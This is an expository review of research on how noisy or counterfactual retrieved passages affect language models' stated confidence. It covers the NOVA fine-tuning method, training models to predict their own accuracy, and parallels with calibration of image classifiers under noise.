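Many systems search a collection of documents and add the retrieved passages to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, studied how bad passages affect stated confidence. Suppose a user asks where Marie Curie was born. A "gold" passage supports the right answer, Warsaw. The noise can take three forms:

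- a counterfactual passage supports a wrong answer, such as Kraków;
- a relevant passage discusses Curie but doesn't mention her birthplace;
- an irrelevant passage is about something else, such as volcanoes.

The study tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are small models trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. The benchmarks were Natural Questions, Bamboogle, StrategyQA and HotpotQA. With three passages retrieved from Wikipedia per question, average ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 depending on the model and search method.

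To isolate the effect of noise, Liu and colleagues compared a gold passage alone with the same passage plus two noisy ones written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They show results for two models on Natural Questions and Bamboogle. Counterfactual passages harmed calibration the most. Confidence stayed about the same as with the gold passage alone, while ECE rose by an average of 31.6% for Llama and 35.1% for the DeepSeek model based on Llama. The paper uses percentages for both relative changes and points of ECE, so these increases could be either. Relevant and irrelevant passages raised average confidence, even though they added no evidence for the answer.

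Liu and colleagues then wrote three rules for the model to follow. If passages contradict each other, it should rely on what it learned in training. It should do the same if no passage helps. If some passages are irrelevant, its answer and confidence should be the same as without them:

$$f(q,\mathcal{P})\approx f(q,\mathcal{P}\setminus\mathcal{P}_{\text{irr}})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\mathcal{P}$ the set of passages and $\mathcal{P}_{\text{irr}}$ the irrelevant ones.

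To build the training data, the researchers had each model answer HotpotQA questions several times, judge the passages and state its confidence. They discarded responses that misjudged a passage or ignored the rules, then for each question kept the response with the lowest Brier score. About 2,000 examples remained for supervised fine-tuning. The table gives average ECE over the four benchmarks.

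| Model | No fine-tuning | Rules in the prompt only | Fine-tuned on answers and confidence only | Full NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.353 | 0.266 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.315 | 0.264 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.440 | 0.311 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.517 | 0.344 |

NOVA lowered ECE by 10.9 points on average. With five passages per question instead of three, it lowered ECE by 8.0 points on the two benchmarks tested. When Contriever, a real search system, supplied the passages, average ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.30. Accuracy held steady or rose for three of the four models.

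Part of the benefit came from the prompt, since stating the rules helped every model even without training. The passage judgements also seem to matter, because fine-tuning on answers and confidence alone made both DeepSeek models worse. NOVA raised average AUROC from 0.66 to 0.73, so it did more than lower every confidence by the same amount. Still, an ECE of about 0.3 is far too high for users to rely on the stated percentages. The main results don't compare the fine-tuned models on gold passages alone, so they can't show how much NOVA reduced the effect of noise itself.

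### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

NOVA teaches a model to judge the evidence it receives. A more general approach is to train a model to predict whether it will answer correctly. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with ten open models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model had to estimate the probability it would give to the correct option. The test questions came from different topics than the training questions.

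The correlation between the models' estimates and their accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. However, the researchers read the estimates from the models' text before training and from their internal signals afterward.

They then checked whether the estimates followed accuracy or merely answer consistency, which they define as

$$C = 1-\frac{H(p)}{\ln M}$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the answer probabilities and $M$ the number of options. Consistency is 1 when all the probability is on one option and 0 when it is evenly spread. A model that gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of three others has an accuracy of 0.01 on that question but a consistency of 0.88.

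On questions close to the training data, the estimates tracked accuracy more closely than consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B on arithmetic, their correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions about unfamiliar topics, they tracked consistency more closely, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for accuracy. The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this carried over between datasets, while they learned to track accuracy later and only within a dataset.

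Consistency is a reasonable guide to correctness where a model is usually right, but it fails when the model reliably picks the same wrong option. The confidence estimates were far too high on many such questions. The study measured correlation rather than ECE, so it doesn't show how well calibrated the estimates were overall. It also didn't include retrieved passages. A counterfactual passage could plausibly make a model consistently wrong, in which case this kind of training might not lower its confidence.

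### Noisy text and noisy pixels

Noise in an image can hide the features that determine its class, so the correct confidence usually falls. This is the main objection to training image models to give matching outputs on clean and noisy inputs. NOVA's rule for irrelevant passages is the same idea applied to text, but the objection doesn't apply. An irrelevant passage next to a gold one hides no evidence, so the correct confidence stays the same. Counterfactual passages add false evidence, and the correct confidence then depends on how reliable the sources are.

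NOVA did not test typing errors, which are closer to pixel noise because they damage the question itself. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) tested a closer case, reworded questions, and found that answers from Llama 2's chat version, which was trained with human feedback, varied more between rewordings than those from its base version. However, rewordings keep the question's meaning, which a bad enough typing error can remove. Pixel noise can also affect language models that accept images, as CRS-Bench found with LLaVA-Med on retinal photographs.

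Evidence directly supports some parallels between language models and image classifiers. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that both are calibrated when training stops near the lowest test loss. Language model developers usually stop there, while image classifier developers often continue training to improve accuracy. Temperature scaling can also transfer poorly in both cases. For Olmo 2, it cut ECE from 15.6% to 6.7% on familiar datasets but only from 13.3% to 11.6% on Arc-Challenge. Language models' confidence also fell too little under counterfactual passages, as image classifiers' confidence does under image corruption. Irrelevant passages, however, raised confidence, whereas corrupting photographs usually lowers it.

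Preference training plausibly makes calibration more fragile under noise, but these studies did not test this. All four models in the NOVA study had been through post-training, and Liu and colleagues did not compare them with their base versions. A direct test would compare the base, supervised and preference-trained versions of one model on the same noisy passages, as Nakkiran and colleagues did with ordinary questions. The results also do not show whether staying close to a well-calibrated earlier model, the idea behind early uncertainty anchoring, would help a language model with misleading passages.
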